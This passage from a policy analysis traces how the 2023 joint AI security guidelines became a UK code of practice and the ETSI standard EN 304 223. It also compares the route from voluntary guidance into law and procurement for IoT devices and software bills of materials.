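| Compute and share a hash of the model files when training ends | 2023 | Recompute the hash and compare | Yes, apart from the timing |
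| Log prompts and other inputs | 2023 | Look for logs, with no minimum period to check them against | Partly |
| Release a model only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation | 2023 | Ask for evidence of an evaluation | Only if there was none |
| Deny access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry | 2026 | Try to connect with an unregistered key | Yes |
| Keep agents where they cannot write to logs | 2026 | Try to change a log from an agent's account | Yes |
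| Require human approval before high-impact actions | 2026 | Compare approvals with the operator's own list of such actions | Partly |
| "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy" | 2026 | Ask for training records | No |

The recommendations that an auditor can check are about what a computer system allows, which can be tested by trying it, while the others depend on how well people did something. If companies respond to firm wording as governments did to the Paris Principles, they will tighten access controls and put less effort into evaluation, even though a poor evaluation could miss the more serious flaw.

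Whether a recommendation can be checked also depends on who is checking. A customer can check a published hash without help, but only someone with access to the operator's systems can try an unregistered key. Outsiders will rarely be able to criticise a company over the registry unless the company publishes test results or lets an auditor in.

### Rewriting a vague recommendation

The agencies advise vendors and operators to "conduct regular security assessments" of their agents. These should include penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which people play the part of attackers. Few security specialists would disagree, but a company that held one short exercise three years ago could say it complies. An invented replacement might read:

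> If an AI agent can change records, spend money or contact outsiders, the organisation running it has people who did not build it try to make it exceed its written permissions. These tests take place before the agent goes into live use and every six months afterwards. Within 14 days of each test, the organisation files a dated report listing the agent's version, every method the testers tried and every attempt that succeeded. If an attempt succeeds, the organisation withdraws the permission it exploited until the testers can no longer repeat the attempt.

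| Part | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Vendors and operators | The organisation running the agent |
| Action | Security assessments | Independent testers try to make the agent exceed its written permissions |
| Evidence | None | A dated report with the version, methods and results |
| Deadline | "Regular" | Before live use, then every six months, with a report within 14 days |

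Suppose a company has run 12 such agents for just over two years. Each needs a test before launch and another after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, so an auditor should find 12 × 5 = 60 reports. If the company can produce only 41, the auditor can tell that 19 are missing without having to decide what "regular" means.

The replacement has weaknesses too. Six months is a guess that the agencies would have to defend. A company could also hire timid testers and still file perfect reports. An expert could notice this from the list of methods, but the list would not prevent it.

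Tests every six months could be expensive for a small charity, too. The charity could avoid them by giving its agent read-only access to records, which would usually be safer anyway.

### The case for leaving things open

One reason agencies avoid this much detail is that technology changes. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that very precise rules fail when something new appears, but distinguishes vague wording, which has unclear limits, from general wording, which covers a broad class. If a park had banned horse-drawn carriages in 1885, it would have had no rule against the cars that appeared a year later. A ban on vehicles would have covered both.

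Canfil tested the idea on 450 people with legal training, who advised on whether an invented treaty restricted a new satellite. Those who read a very specific treaty readily applied it to a familiar type of satellite but were reluctant to apply it to one with an unusual orbit. Those who read a looser treaty tended to apply it to both, even when their client was a government that wanted permission to launch. The looser treaty mixed general provisions with vague ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. The participants were also interpreting a binding treaty, and an engineer following voluntary advice may care less about credibility.

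The history of chemical weapons treaties supports the same conclusion. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans chemical weapons in fewer than 350 words, and governments applied it to tear gas some four decades later. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much longer, yet its lists of substances omitted Russia's novichok nerve agents. Canfil blames the convention's precision, but the two treaties differ less than this suggests, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. It uses lists for inspection and a broad definition for everything else, and AI guidance could do the same.

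These are reasons to make wording general, but not to make it vague. The invented recommendation above is general about which agents it covers, since it does not mention language models, but it is precise about what to do with them. The phrase "appropriate and effective" leaves the duty itself unclear, which is unhelpful however the technology changes.

Drafters can also put fast-changing details in a separate document. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies refer developers to CISA's 2025 draft of minimum elements for software bills of materials. A new version replaced that draft within three months, so a pointer to the latest edition would have lasted longer. Bellman warns, though, that readers are less likely to carry out advice correctly if they have to follow a chain of references to find the important details.

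Recommendations are also vague because users differ. A bank with a security team and a school with one technician cannot follow the same testing schedule. But if the recommendation is only to test at "appropriate" intervals, the school cannot know what would be enough, and the bank can adopt a schedule suited to the school. Separate requirements for different levels of risk would help with both problems, though they would make the text longer.

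Vague wording also makes it easier for more governments to agree on a text and sign it. This is the strongest argument for vague wording, because a precise text with two signatories may never become widely known. But Linos and Pegram's results cast doubt on the value of extra signatures if getting them makes the recommendation too weak to change anything. A lead agency could instead ask the whole coalition to sign the general aims and let a smaller group publish the precise version.

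Security practitioners complained about vagueness as soon as the 2023 Guidelines came out. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, welcomed the attention to AI security but called the text "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". Joseph Carson of the security company Delinea was more favourable, praising its clear definition of scope. These are first reactions from employees of security vendors, but Thacker's complaint applies well to the passage on evaluation, though not to the advice on hashes.

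Chris Hughes of Endor Labs, who was also a fellow at CISA, thought the Guidelines would help organisations that did not know where to start but do little for those that already had decent security. Barrera and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the Guidelines would help even the first group. Beginners need the agencies to write down the missing steps, which experienced readers can often work out for themselves.

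Hughes's main objection was that the advice is voluntary, and he contrasted it with European texts that use "must" instead of "should". The agencies could reply that most of them have no power to impose requirements on AI providers. Stronger verbs would not have made the advice less vague, since a company that must carry out an appropriate evaluation still has to decide what is appropriate. A regulator or a court could eventually define that for a binding rule, but with joint guidance the agencies have to define it when they write the text.

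## Turning guidance into a technical standard

A standards body can make a joint document's vague recommendations more precise. The best-documented attempt began with the 2023 Guidelines, which British officials rewrote as a national code of practice. ETSI, the European standards body, had earlier built on Britain's code for connected devices. It published the new code as a technical specification and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223, two years and eleven days after the Guidelines appeared.

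| Text | Who held the pen | Who could object | Approval | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Guidelines, 27 Nov 2023 | NCSC, with CISA | The other 21 agencies | Each agency decided whether to sign | First text |
| AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, 31 Jan 2025 | UK science and technology ministry, with the NCSC | Anyone, for 12 weeks | The UK government decided | Named who must do what; added a principle on disposal |
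| TS 104 223, April 2025 | ETSI's committee on securing AI | ETSI's members | The committee | Added links to the EU's AI Act |
| EN 304 223, 8 Dec 2025 | The same committee | National standards bodies and those who commented through them | Vote of the national bodies | Made all outside references optional |

### From joint guidelines to a British code

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft of the code in May 2024. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the draft as based on the 2023 Guidelines and announces the plan to take it to ETSI. The titles of at least seven of the draft's 12 principles repeat headings from the Guidelines word for word, such as "Secure your supply chain".

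DSIT changed the wording, though. In 2023 the agencies addressed the reader as "you" and described good practice as if it were already happening. Almost every provision in the final version of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names who has to act: developers, the "system operators" who deploy AI, or the "data custodians" who control the data. The Code also uses the vocabulary of standards bodies, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of its 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall".

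A company can ignore all 72 provisions without breaking the law. But officials expect anyone who claims to follow the Code to meet every "shall" provision, so a customer can hold a supplier to that claim. The G7's SBOM for AI makes every element optional, so customers can't hold suppliers to it in the same way.

DSIT did less about vagueness. Officials removed fixed time periods from the staff training provisions and cut back the testing provisions after some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. The resulting principle calls for "appropriate" testing, the same word that lets suppliers avoid a firm obligation in the 2023 text. DSIT put the practical detail in a separate implementation guide, which it commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos.

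### What 123 responses can show

The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses to the draft. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80 per cent supported the proposed approach, 11 per cent opposed it and 9 per cent did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 per cent for supply chain security to 90 per cent for staff awareness. Between 101 and 108 respondents answered each of these questions.

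Few respondents were governments. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists five responses from governments, ten from industry associations and nine from membership bodies. Two responses came from other parts of the British government. If the five include those two, only three came from abroad, compared with the 17 other countries that had signed the Guidelines.

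Nobody drew these respondents at random, so the percentages cannot show how many AI companies supported the Code. An invented example shows how far off they could be. Suppose 600 of 1,000 companies like a proposal and 400 dislike it. If 10 per cent of the supporters reply but only 4 per cent of the opponents, officials receive 60 favourable responses and 16 hostile ones, and can report support of

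60 / 76 = 79 per cent

when the true figure is 60. Opponents may equally be the keener group, in which case the reported figure would be too low. A trade association also counts as one response however many members it has.

The main question was a poor measure of opinion because it asked about the Code and the plan for an ETSI standard together. Some of those who answered "no" thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately.

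Respondents were also mostly British. Of the 72 organisations that disclosed where they were based, 54 per cent were in the UK and 7 per cent, or about five, were in the rest of Europe, whose standards bodies would later vote on the text.

A self-selected sample is much more useful for finding mistakes, since only one competent reader has to notice each mistake. The draft called one group "data controllers". Respondents pointed out that the term already has a meaning in data protection law, so officials replaced it with "data custodians".

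When asked whether the draft contained enough detail, 45 per cent of respondents said yes, 32 per cent said no and the rest did not know. The government called this a majority in favour, though it was less than half, and cited it as one reason for not adding sub-provisions to the Code. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail.

### What ETSI added

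The UK government said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. On 31 January 2025 the government still described submitting the Code as a plan. By the end of April, ETSI's committee on securing AI had already published TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A technical specification needs only the approval of the committee that drafts it, so no country had to vote.

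ETSI (2025) announced that the specification had 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles", the same ones as the Code. The committee did not add or remove any provisions, and most of its edits removed UK-specific wording, such as changing "UK consumers" to "consumers". Its most useful addition was a note that the Code's developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act and its system operators can be "deployers".

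This differs greatly from what Bellman found for connected devices, where ETSI split and expanded a British code until it had more than twice as many separate items. Before ETSI received the AI text, DSIT had already done most of whatever work went into turning principles into requirements. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, by DSIT official Issy Hall, nevertheless presents the European Standard as turning secure-by-design principles into "clear, testable requirements".

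Shared mistakes are good evidence that the ETSI texts derive from DSIT's. Scholars use the same kind of evidence to trace how manuscripts were copied, because two scribes rarely make the same mistake independently. DSIT defined "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which is close to the opposite of what the name suggests. The ETSI specification and the European Standard both repeat this definition. Both also include a sentence explaining that "the voluntary Code" places expectations on developers, although neither document is that code.

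Another error may have begun in DSIT's own documents. The government's response to the consultation reports that officials had strengthened a provision on monitoring infrastructure from "should" to "shall", but the published Code has "should", and ETSI kept it both times. ETSI also appears to have made an error of its own in the principle on protecting assets, by swapping the numbers of the clauses it cites for securing data and for open source.

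### How a European Standard is voted on

A European Standard needs wider approval than a specification. Under the procedure ETSI used, each country's national standards body collects comments at home and casts a vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Commenting and voting were both open from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The British Standards Institution votes for Britain. Hall mentions that the AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative, held a consultation session for industry on 6 November.

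The national bodies approved the text. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that they had reviewed it extensively. But the published standard includes no vote tally, so outsiders cannot tell which countries had doubts.

ETSI made one real change between April and December. The specification listed 21 outside documents, including the 2023 Guidelines, as "necessary" for applying it. Read literally, this meant a company needed the 2023 beta framework that OpenAI wrote to manage risks from its own models, as well as both a draft and the final version of the same NIST framework. In the European Standard, all of these documents are optional. The correction was sensible, but a company can now conform to the standard without reading the 2023 Guidelines.

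The committee had made that change before voting began. After three months of comments and voting, the 72 provisions had the same wording as in April. The national bodies may have been satisfied with them. The remaining mistakes suggest that at least some reviewers did not read very closely.

Once a European Standard passes, national bodies have to carry it out, whichever way they voted. For EN 304 223 they had three tasks:

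- announce the standard by 31 March 2026
- publish it as a national standard, or endorse it, by 30 September 2026
- withdraw any conflicting national standard by the same date.

Companies have no such duty unless a law or contract creates one.

### One requirement in four texts

The section "Document your data, models and prompts" in the 2023 Guidelines lists security information that a provider's records should contain. The items appear in the same order in all four texts, but one is missing from the later three.

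| | 2023 Guidelines | UK Code | TS 104 223 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "You" | "Developers" | Same as Code | Same as Code |
| Records cover training data sources, scope and limits, guardrails, retention time, review frequency and failure modes | "includes" | "should ensure" | Same as Code | Same as Code |
| Hashes | "cryptographic hashes or signatures", as an item in the list | "shall release cryptographic hashes", as a separate provision | Same as Code | Same as Code |
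| Number | None | 8.1.1 and 8.1.2 | 5.2.4-1.1 and 5.2.4-1.2 | 5.2.4-1.1 and 5.2.4-1.2 |

The consultation produced the only important change. The May 2024 draft still listed hashes among the things developers "should" record. Respondents argued that a hash is useful only if the developer releases it, so that customers can check their copy of a model. DSIT gave hashes their own provision and, also at respondents' request, changed "should" to "shall".

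The later texts are firmer than the agencies' original guidance. They omit the timing from the advice on hashes, which was the only part of that advice an auditor could not check.

They also drop "signatures", which is a loss. According to the Code, the hashes should let customers verify that a component is authentic. But an attacker who can replace a model file on a website may also be able to replace the hash published next to it so that the two match. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires the developer's secret key. In its consultation response, the government explains that it removed "cryptographic hashes or signatures" from the old provision so that a new one could cover the release of hashes. It gives no reason for leaving out signatures, so officials may have dropped them by accident, and none of the later drafters put them back.

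The new provision covers only components that a developer makes available to others. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access over the internet may therefore have nothing to release.

The other items on the list are still recommendations. If companies react to firm wording as governments did to the Paris Principles, those that adopt the standard will be quicker to publish hashes than to describe how their models fail.

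### A principle that the 2023 text lacked

The four stages in the agencies' 2023 guidance did not include the end of a system's life, and DSIT's draft had no principle on it either. The omission mattered because a retired model can still contain confidential information from its training data, which is left unprotected if a copy is forgotten.

The idea of covering the end of an AI system's life came from a small number of consultation respondents. Of the 100 who answered a question about missing material, 48 explained what they would add. The government lists the end of life among the themes that fewer than 15 per cent of respondents raised, which means at most 14 people, or seven if officials calculated the share from the 48. DSIT still added Principle 13, "Ensure proper data and model disposal". It cited the feedback, a wish to align with other international work, and British support for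 a Council of Europe declaration that refers to the OECD's definition of the AI life cycle, which can include the end of life.

Principle 13 has two provisions. A developer or operator that decides to retire a system "shall" involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. A developer or operator that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data "shall" also involve the custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The instruction to dispose of shared assets is hard to follow, since a company that shares a model presumably means to keep it.

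ETSI repaired a sentence in which DSIT had written that disposal "will protect AI security issues", by inserting "against". It left both requirements alone.

The disposal principle is therefore part of a European Standard although the 23 agencies never agreed to it. It was included because a ministry agreed with a handful of responses to a public consultation. Treating EN 304 223 as the 2023 Guidelines in a new format would wrongly attribute the principle to the agencies. Conversely, the agencies' advice on managing "technical debt", the later work created by engineering shortcuts, has no counterpart in the Code or in either ETSI text.

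### Slovenia and Estonia

Slovenia did not sign the 2023 Guidelines, but its standards institute published the ETSI standard on 6 January 2026. The institute had closed its own public enquiry on 30 November 2025, eight days before the European vote ended. The Slovenian edition has a Slovenian title and summary, with a cover note that the text is identical to ETSI's.

Slovenia's institute published the ETSI standard because the rules of the European system require it, so its publication does not show that a government outside the original group chose to take up the text as its own. Estonia's institute was following the same rules, although Estonia did sign in 2023. The Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025, six days before Slovenia published. The dates give no sign that signing made a country keener to adopt the standard, or that not signing made it more reluctant.

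More than 30 countries belong to that system, but only eight of them signed the 2023 Guidelines: Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and the UK. The evidence of the norm's adoption is ETSI's decision to take up the text, together with any support national bodies gave it in the vote. National implementation after the vote was administrative. Adding the other members to the 18 original signatories would therefore count one vote more than 20 times, and would not show that the norm is approaching Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states.

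Automatic adoption can still matter later. A Slovenian hospital buying an AI system can now cite a national standard, which is easier to defend to its lawyers than a British code. A catalogue entry does not show whether hospitals do this. Adoption by a standards body in a country such as Kenya or Vietnam would be better evidence of spread than adoption by any number of European bodies, because it would be voluntary.

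### The British Code and conformity tests

The British government promised in January 2025 to update its Code to mirror the ETSI standard. A year later, techUK, the British technology trade association, expected the change "soon" in its notice *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). The UK government's page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) lists no update since publication, so the promise appears unfulfilled.

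The delay matters less than it might, because the provisions barely differ. A British developer that follows the Code already meets nearly everything in EN 304 223. The Code lacks the standard's notes on the AI Act, but these are useful mainly to companies that sell in the EU.

The lack of an agreed way to test conformity is a more serious problem. ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess systems against the standard. EN 304 223 refers to it as though it already existed, but techUK described it as still in development in January 2026, and it is unclear whether ETSI has finished it since. Without it, each assessor has to decide what counts as "proportionate" protection for a confidential model, and their decisions may differ.

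Even with a finished method, someone still has to train assessors, check their work and issue certificates that buyers recognise. Some respondents to the British consultation asked for a certification scheme, and the government replied that it was in discussions with the certification industry. A study it had commissioned found that many British firms already sold services related to the Code's provisions. These firms could start testing quickly, but their reports will be hard to compare until they share a method.

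### Overlap with other standards

EN 304 223 joined many existing AI standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. According to the paper, a new standard that differs from existing ones may improve on them but adds to the confusion, while one that repeats them is simpler to follow but entrenches their mistakes.

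The British and ETSI drafters mostly repeated earlier guidance. They list earlier documents at the start of most principles, and these lists roughly show the overlap.

| Body | Document | Use in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 22989, on AI concepts | ETSI matches its five phases to the life cycle in this standard |
| ISO/IEC | 27001, on managing information security | Reference for the principle on threats |
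| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Reference for the principle on staff awareness |
| NIST | Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Reference for the principle on threats |
| OWASP, a non-profit for software security | AI Exchange | Reference for 10 of the 13 principles |
| NCSC, CISA and partners | 2023 Guidelines | Reference for 7 of the 13 principles |

The references do not amount to mutual recognition. A provider that has documented its work under NIST's framework gets no automatic credit towards EN 304 223 and may have to describe the same test twice for customers in Europe and the United States. The duty to withdraw conflicting standards does not change this, because it applies only to national standards within the European system.

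ISO and IEC, the main global standards bodies, have also been preparing guidance on security threats to AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, ETSI's two European counterparts, have a joint committee writing standards to support the AI Act. The NCSC's slides mention consulting all four while ETSI turned its specification into a European Standard, with the aim of aligning it with the Act. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Scott Cadzow, the chair of ETSI's committee, says ETSI has also compared its programme with what the Act needs to find gaps. These contacts reduce the risk that the organisations will contradict each other, but they can still publish several texts that give similar advice in different words.

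National agencies have also issued more guidance. In October 2024, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which had signed the 2023 Guidelines, published its own guidelines on securing AI systems, and the UK government's implementation guide cites them. Such borrowing fits Slaughter's account of regulator networks but is less helpful to a company looking for a focal point. EN 304 223 may become one in Europe, where every national catalogue should now contain the same wording. It has no comparable advantage in the United States or Asia.

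### Whether Britain would have done it anyway

A sceptic could accept that all of this happened but deny that the joint document caused any of it, and credit EN 304 223 to British standards diplomacy instead. The NCSC led the work on the Guidelines, DSIT wrote the Code and took it to ETSI, and DSIT worked with the British Standards Institution to gather views during the vote. Britain's earlier code for connected devices had reached ETSI without a joint text by 23 agencies, so officials knew the process and had shown that they could complete it without one. They also had other material, including OWASP's, which they cite under more principles than they cite the Guidelines.

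The sceptic is probably right that some British-inspired standard on AI security would exist today even without the joint guidance, but its contents would probably be different. The seven copied titles and the list of items for a provider's records came from a text that 23 agencies had approved. A ministry starting from OWASP's material would have covered many of the same threats, but it is very unlikely to have produced the same list in the same order.

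It is harder to judge whether the 18 countries' support helped the standard win approval. British officials thought it was worth mentioning. Hall points out that cyber agencies around the world endorsed the Guidelines, and Wiggin, a law firm, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer as saying that Britain produced the Code "in collaboration with global partners". Eight of the voting countries had signed the Guidelines, and their standards bodies may have found it easier to approve advice that their own security agencies had already endorsed. But standards bodies are separate from those agencies, and nothing published shows that any standards body gave the Guidelines as a reason for its vote. A comment from the German or Polish body citing the Guidelines would be good evidence of the joint document's influence.

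Under both explanations, the other signatories played a small part. None of the four texts shows another government taking the lead after November 2023. A lead agency that wants its document to become a standard should therefore decide before publication which signatory will take it to a standards body and which ministry will pay for the two years of work.

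## Moving guidance into law, procurement and contracts

Neither EN 304 223 nor the joint guidance behind it binds a company until a law or contract relies on it. Voluntary text can gain force by at least seven routes, which differ mainly in who can penalize a company for ignoring it.

| Route | Who can act against the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a law | A regulator | British rules on connected devices refer to four provisions of an ETSI standard |
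| Harmonised standard | National authorities, though a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of compliance | EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, since October 2026 |
| Procurement condition | A government buyer | US agencies' requests for software bills of materials (SBOMs) after 2021 |
| Supervisor's expectation | A regulator that approves products or supervises firms | US reviews of medical devices, where a poor SBOM can stop an application |
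| Contract clause | The other party | A proposed US clause on keeping logs after an AI security incident |
| Insurance term | The insurer | Travelers' 2022 lawsuit over a customer's answers about login security |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court or an enforcement agency | *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) |

Only the harmonised standard and the clause on logs concern AI, and none of the seven examples rests on the 2023 Guidelines.

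### A British code that became law

Britain's 2018 security code for connected devices took five and a half years to go from voluntary advice to law. Officials had begun serious work on voluntary principles in 2016, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 Oct 2018 | The government publishes a voluntary code with 13 guidelines |
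| 19 Feb 2019 | ETSI announces a technical specification, TS 103 645 |
| June 2020 | ETSI publishes a European Standard, EN 303 645 |
| Dec 2022 | The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act receives royal assent |
| 14 Sept 2023 | A minister signs the regulations that set out the detailed duties |
| 29 Apr 2024 | The duties take effect |

From the start, ETSI presented its 2019 specification as a basis for future certification schemes, according to IoTAustralia's *ETSI updates standard for consumer IoT devices* (2020). The UK government also gave manufacturers time to prepare; techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT* notes that it published a full draft of the regulations in April 2023, a year before they took effect.

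The UK government put three guidelines first in its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) because it expected them to bring the largest short-term security benefits. Parts of those guidelines became law.

| Guideline | Voluntary code, 2018 | Legal duty since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwords | Unique, with no universal factory default | Unique to each product or set by the user; a unique password must not be easy to guess |
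| 2. Vulnerability reports | Offer a public contact and act on reports in a timely manner | Publish a contact, and say when people who report a flaw will hear back |
| 3. Software updates | Provide secure and timely updates, and publish the minimum support period with reasons | Publish the minimum support period, with an end date, and do not shorten it |
| 4 to 13 | Ten other subjects, including encryption, storage of credentials and deletion of personal data | None under this law |

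(Guideline 8 tells companies to obey data protection law, which bound them already.)

Only the password guideline, the one that passed Bellman's test of actionable advice, became law more or less in full. For vulnerability reports and updates, the law requires companies to publish information, but it sets no deadline for fixing flaws and no minimum support period. A camera maker that promises three months of security updates complies if it publishes the end date properly. It must show that date on its own website as prominently as the product's main characteristics, so this duty works only if shoppers read the date.

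The way the law uses the ETSI standard matters for anyone who hopes to see EN 304 223 in a statute. The regulations, the UK government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), do not order anyone to follow EN 303 645. They state the duties in their own words, then treat a manufacturer as compliant if it meets the matching provisions of the standard: 5.1-1 and, where relevant, 5.1-2 on passwords, 5.2-1 on reports and 5.3-13 on the support period. Pandza and Meister (2020), in slides for ETSI, count 33 requirements and 35 recommendations in the standard. British law therefore refers to

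4 / 68 = 6 per cent

of its provisions. A company that claims to conform to the whole standard has to meet all 33 requirements and record a reason for each recommendation it leaves out. The law did not take over that rule.

The regulations also name one version of the standard, dated 19 June 2020, so ETSI's later revisions don't change anyone's duties in Britain. Legislators keep control, but they have to amend the regulations to adopt a newer version.

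### What the law added to the code

ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that the voluntary code had made little difference. If so, a standards body can adopt a text and several countries can include it in their plans without most manufacturers changing their practices.

Downs and colleagues would suspect that the government then picked the easiest items for its law, and there is some evidence for this. Manufacturers and industry representatives told researchers for the UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* that the requirements were generally straightforward to implement, except for publishing how long updates would last. But many firms may not have taken even easy precautions. A default password shared by a million cameras is easy to remove, for example, and an attacker who knows it can take over all of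 them. The NCSC argued, in a statement that appears in slides on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that the top three principles would make the most fundamental difference to how vulnerable these products are.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law and can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of turnover, according to Privacy World's *What is the PSTI?* (2024). But the list of actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026 has five entries, none of them under the product security rules. The nearest in subject is a ban on supplying a network cable that did not match its declared fire rating. Six months of notices is a small sample, and officials had promised in the UK government's *Regulations*, a guidance page for businesses, to be "pragmatic and proportionate" with those who fall short. They may have settled cases by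 letter. Manufacturers may also have complied because they feared a fine, even though nobody had yet paid one.

The ETSI standard has had more influence abroad than the British law could have had alone. Finland launched a security label for devices in November 2019, with criteria based on the ETSI text, and had awarded it to fitness watches and smart hubs by the time ETSI (2020) announced the finished standard. Singapore and Japan later created their own labels. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told a parliamentary committee on 4 November 2025 that both schemes are based on the ETSI standard, EN 303 645, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025). Britain has since amended its regulations so that a valid label of any level from Singapore, or a first-level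 label from Japan, counts as compliance. Narayan said that more than 90 countries helped develop the standard, which seems high because ETSI had members from 65 countries at the time.

Regulators can recognise one another's labels only if they know what products are tested for under each one. The British, Japanese and Singaporean officials could compare numbered provisions, but a joint document calling for "appropriate" measures would not have allowed such a comparison.

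Singapore could plausibly introduce a similar label for AI products, since its Cyber Security Agency already runs the one for devices and has its own guidelines on securing AI systems. National guidelines can bring a joint document more readers, but they add no legal force. Buyers could require a label showing that an AI product had been tested against EN 304 223.

EN 303 645 took three years and ten months to go from publication to binding law. At the same speed, EN 304 223 would become binding in October 2029. One precedent is a poor basis for a forecast, though, and fewer of EN 304 223's provisions may become law than its drafters expect.

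### SBOMs, which began with a buyer

The American text on software bills of materials (SBOMs) instead began with procurement. The US government wanted SBOMs for the software it bought, and foreign agencies signed the text five years later.

In May 2021 a presidential order on cyber security required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, to define the minimum elements of a software bill of materials (SBOM), which it did in July. The White House budget office then issued two memoranda directing federal agencies to obtain suppliers' attestations about their software and, where appropriate, SBOMs. This gave companies that wanted federal business a commercial reason to produce SBOMs, although no law required them to.

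Other American authorities used SBOMs with very different degrees of force, which Morgan Lewis sets out:

- Medical devices: since March 2023 a statute has required an SBOM from companies that seek approval for devices with cyber risks. The Food and Drug Administration has indicated that it may refuse even to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient.
- Connected vehicles: the Commerce Department proposed that importers and manufacturers file an SBOM or its hardware equivalent every year, as part of a rule against Chinese and Russian components. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, in force since March 2025, they certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep supporting documents, which may include an SBOM, in case officials ask.
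- General federal buying: in January 2026 the budget office withdrew its memoranda and left each agency to decide what to ask for, according to the risk. The presidential order of 2021 stayed in place.

Governments can introduce and withdraw procurement conditions quickly. The US government did not need a vote in Congress to require attestations or to drop the requirement.

Six months after that retreat, the minimum elements became an international document. A notice from New Zealand's NCSC, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026), dates it 31 July 2026 and lists the co-authors, including India's CERT-In. The new text replaces the 2021 version and has 17 data fields instead of seven. The additions include a hash and licence for each component and the author's digital signature. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaces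 the field "supplier name" with "component producer" because people could not tell whether a distributor counted as a supplier.

The text is still aimed at buyers. Its first recommendation is that organisations request SBOMs that satisfy the new elements, but it adds that the elements "do not create new requirements". It therefore lost much of its force as a condition of federal purchasing in the same year that 15 foreign co-authors signed on.

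Governments may have joined at that point because they wanted a common definition for duties that they or their neighbours already impose. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Germany's BSI has its own technical requirements for SBOMs, and CERT-In had published guidelines before it joined. A software company that sells in all these places has good reason to want one list of fields. The foreign agencies signed after American pressure on suppliers had eased, which fits the focal-point account better than the idea that Washington imposed its text. The timing does not prove the focal-point account, because the agencies had also been working together on SBOMs for years and may have signed out of habit.

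India's signature is better evidence of adoption than Slovenia's automatic publication of EN 304 223, because CERT-In chose to sign. However, the signature does not show how many Indian companies produce SBOMs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act has two main duties on cyber security. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of attack or weakness:

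- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make a model fail
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model itself.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their providers must ensure an adequate level of cyber security for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

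White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law changing the Act's application dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber security of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber security of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
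| Cyber security of high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

Late standards were one of the reasons for the delay. *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states in its preamble that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Legislators had left the Act's technical detail to standards bodies, so they had to wait for those bodies.

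### Whether EN 304 223 counts under the Act

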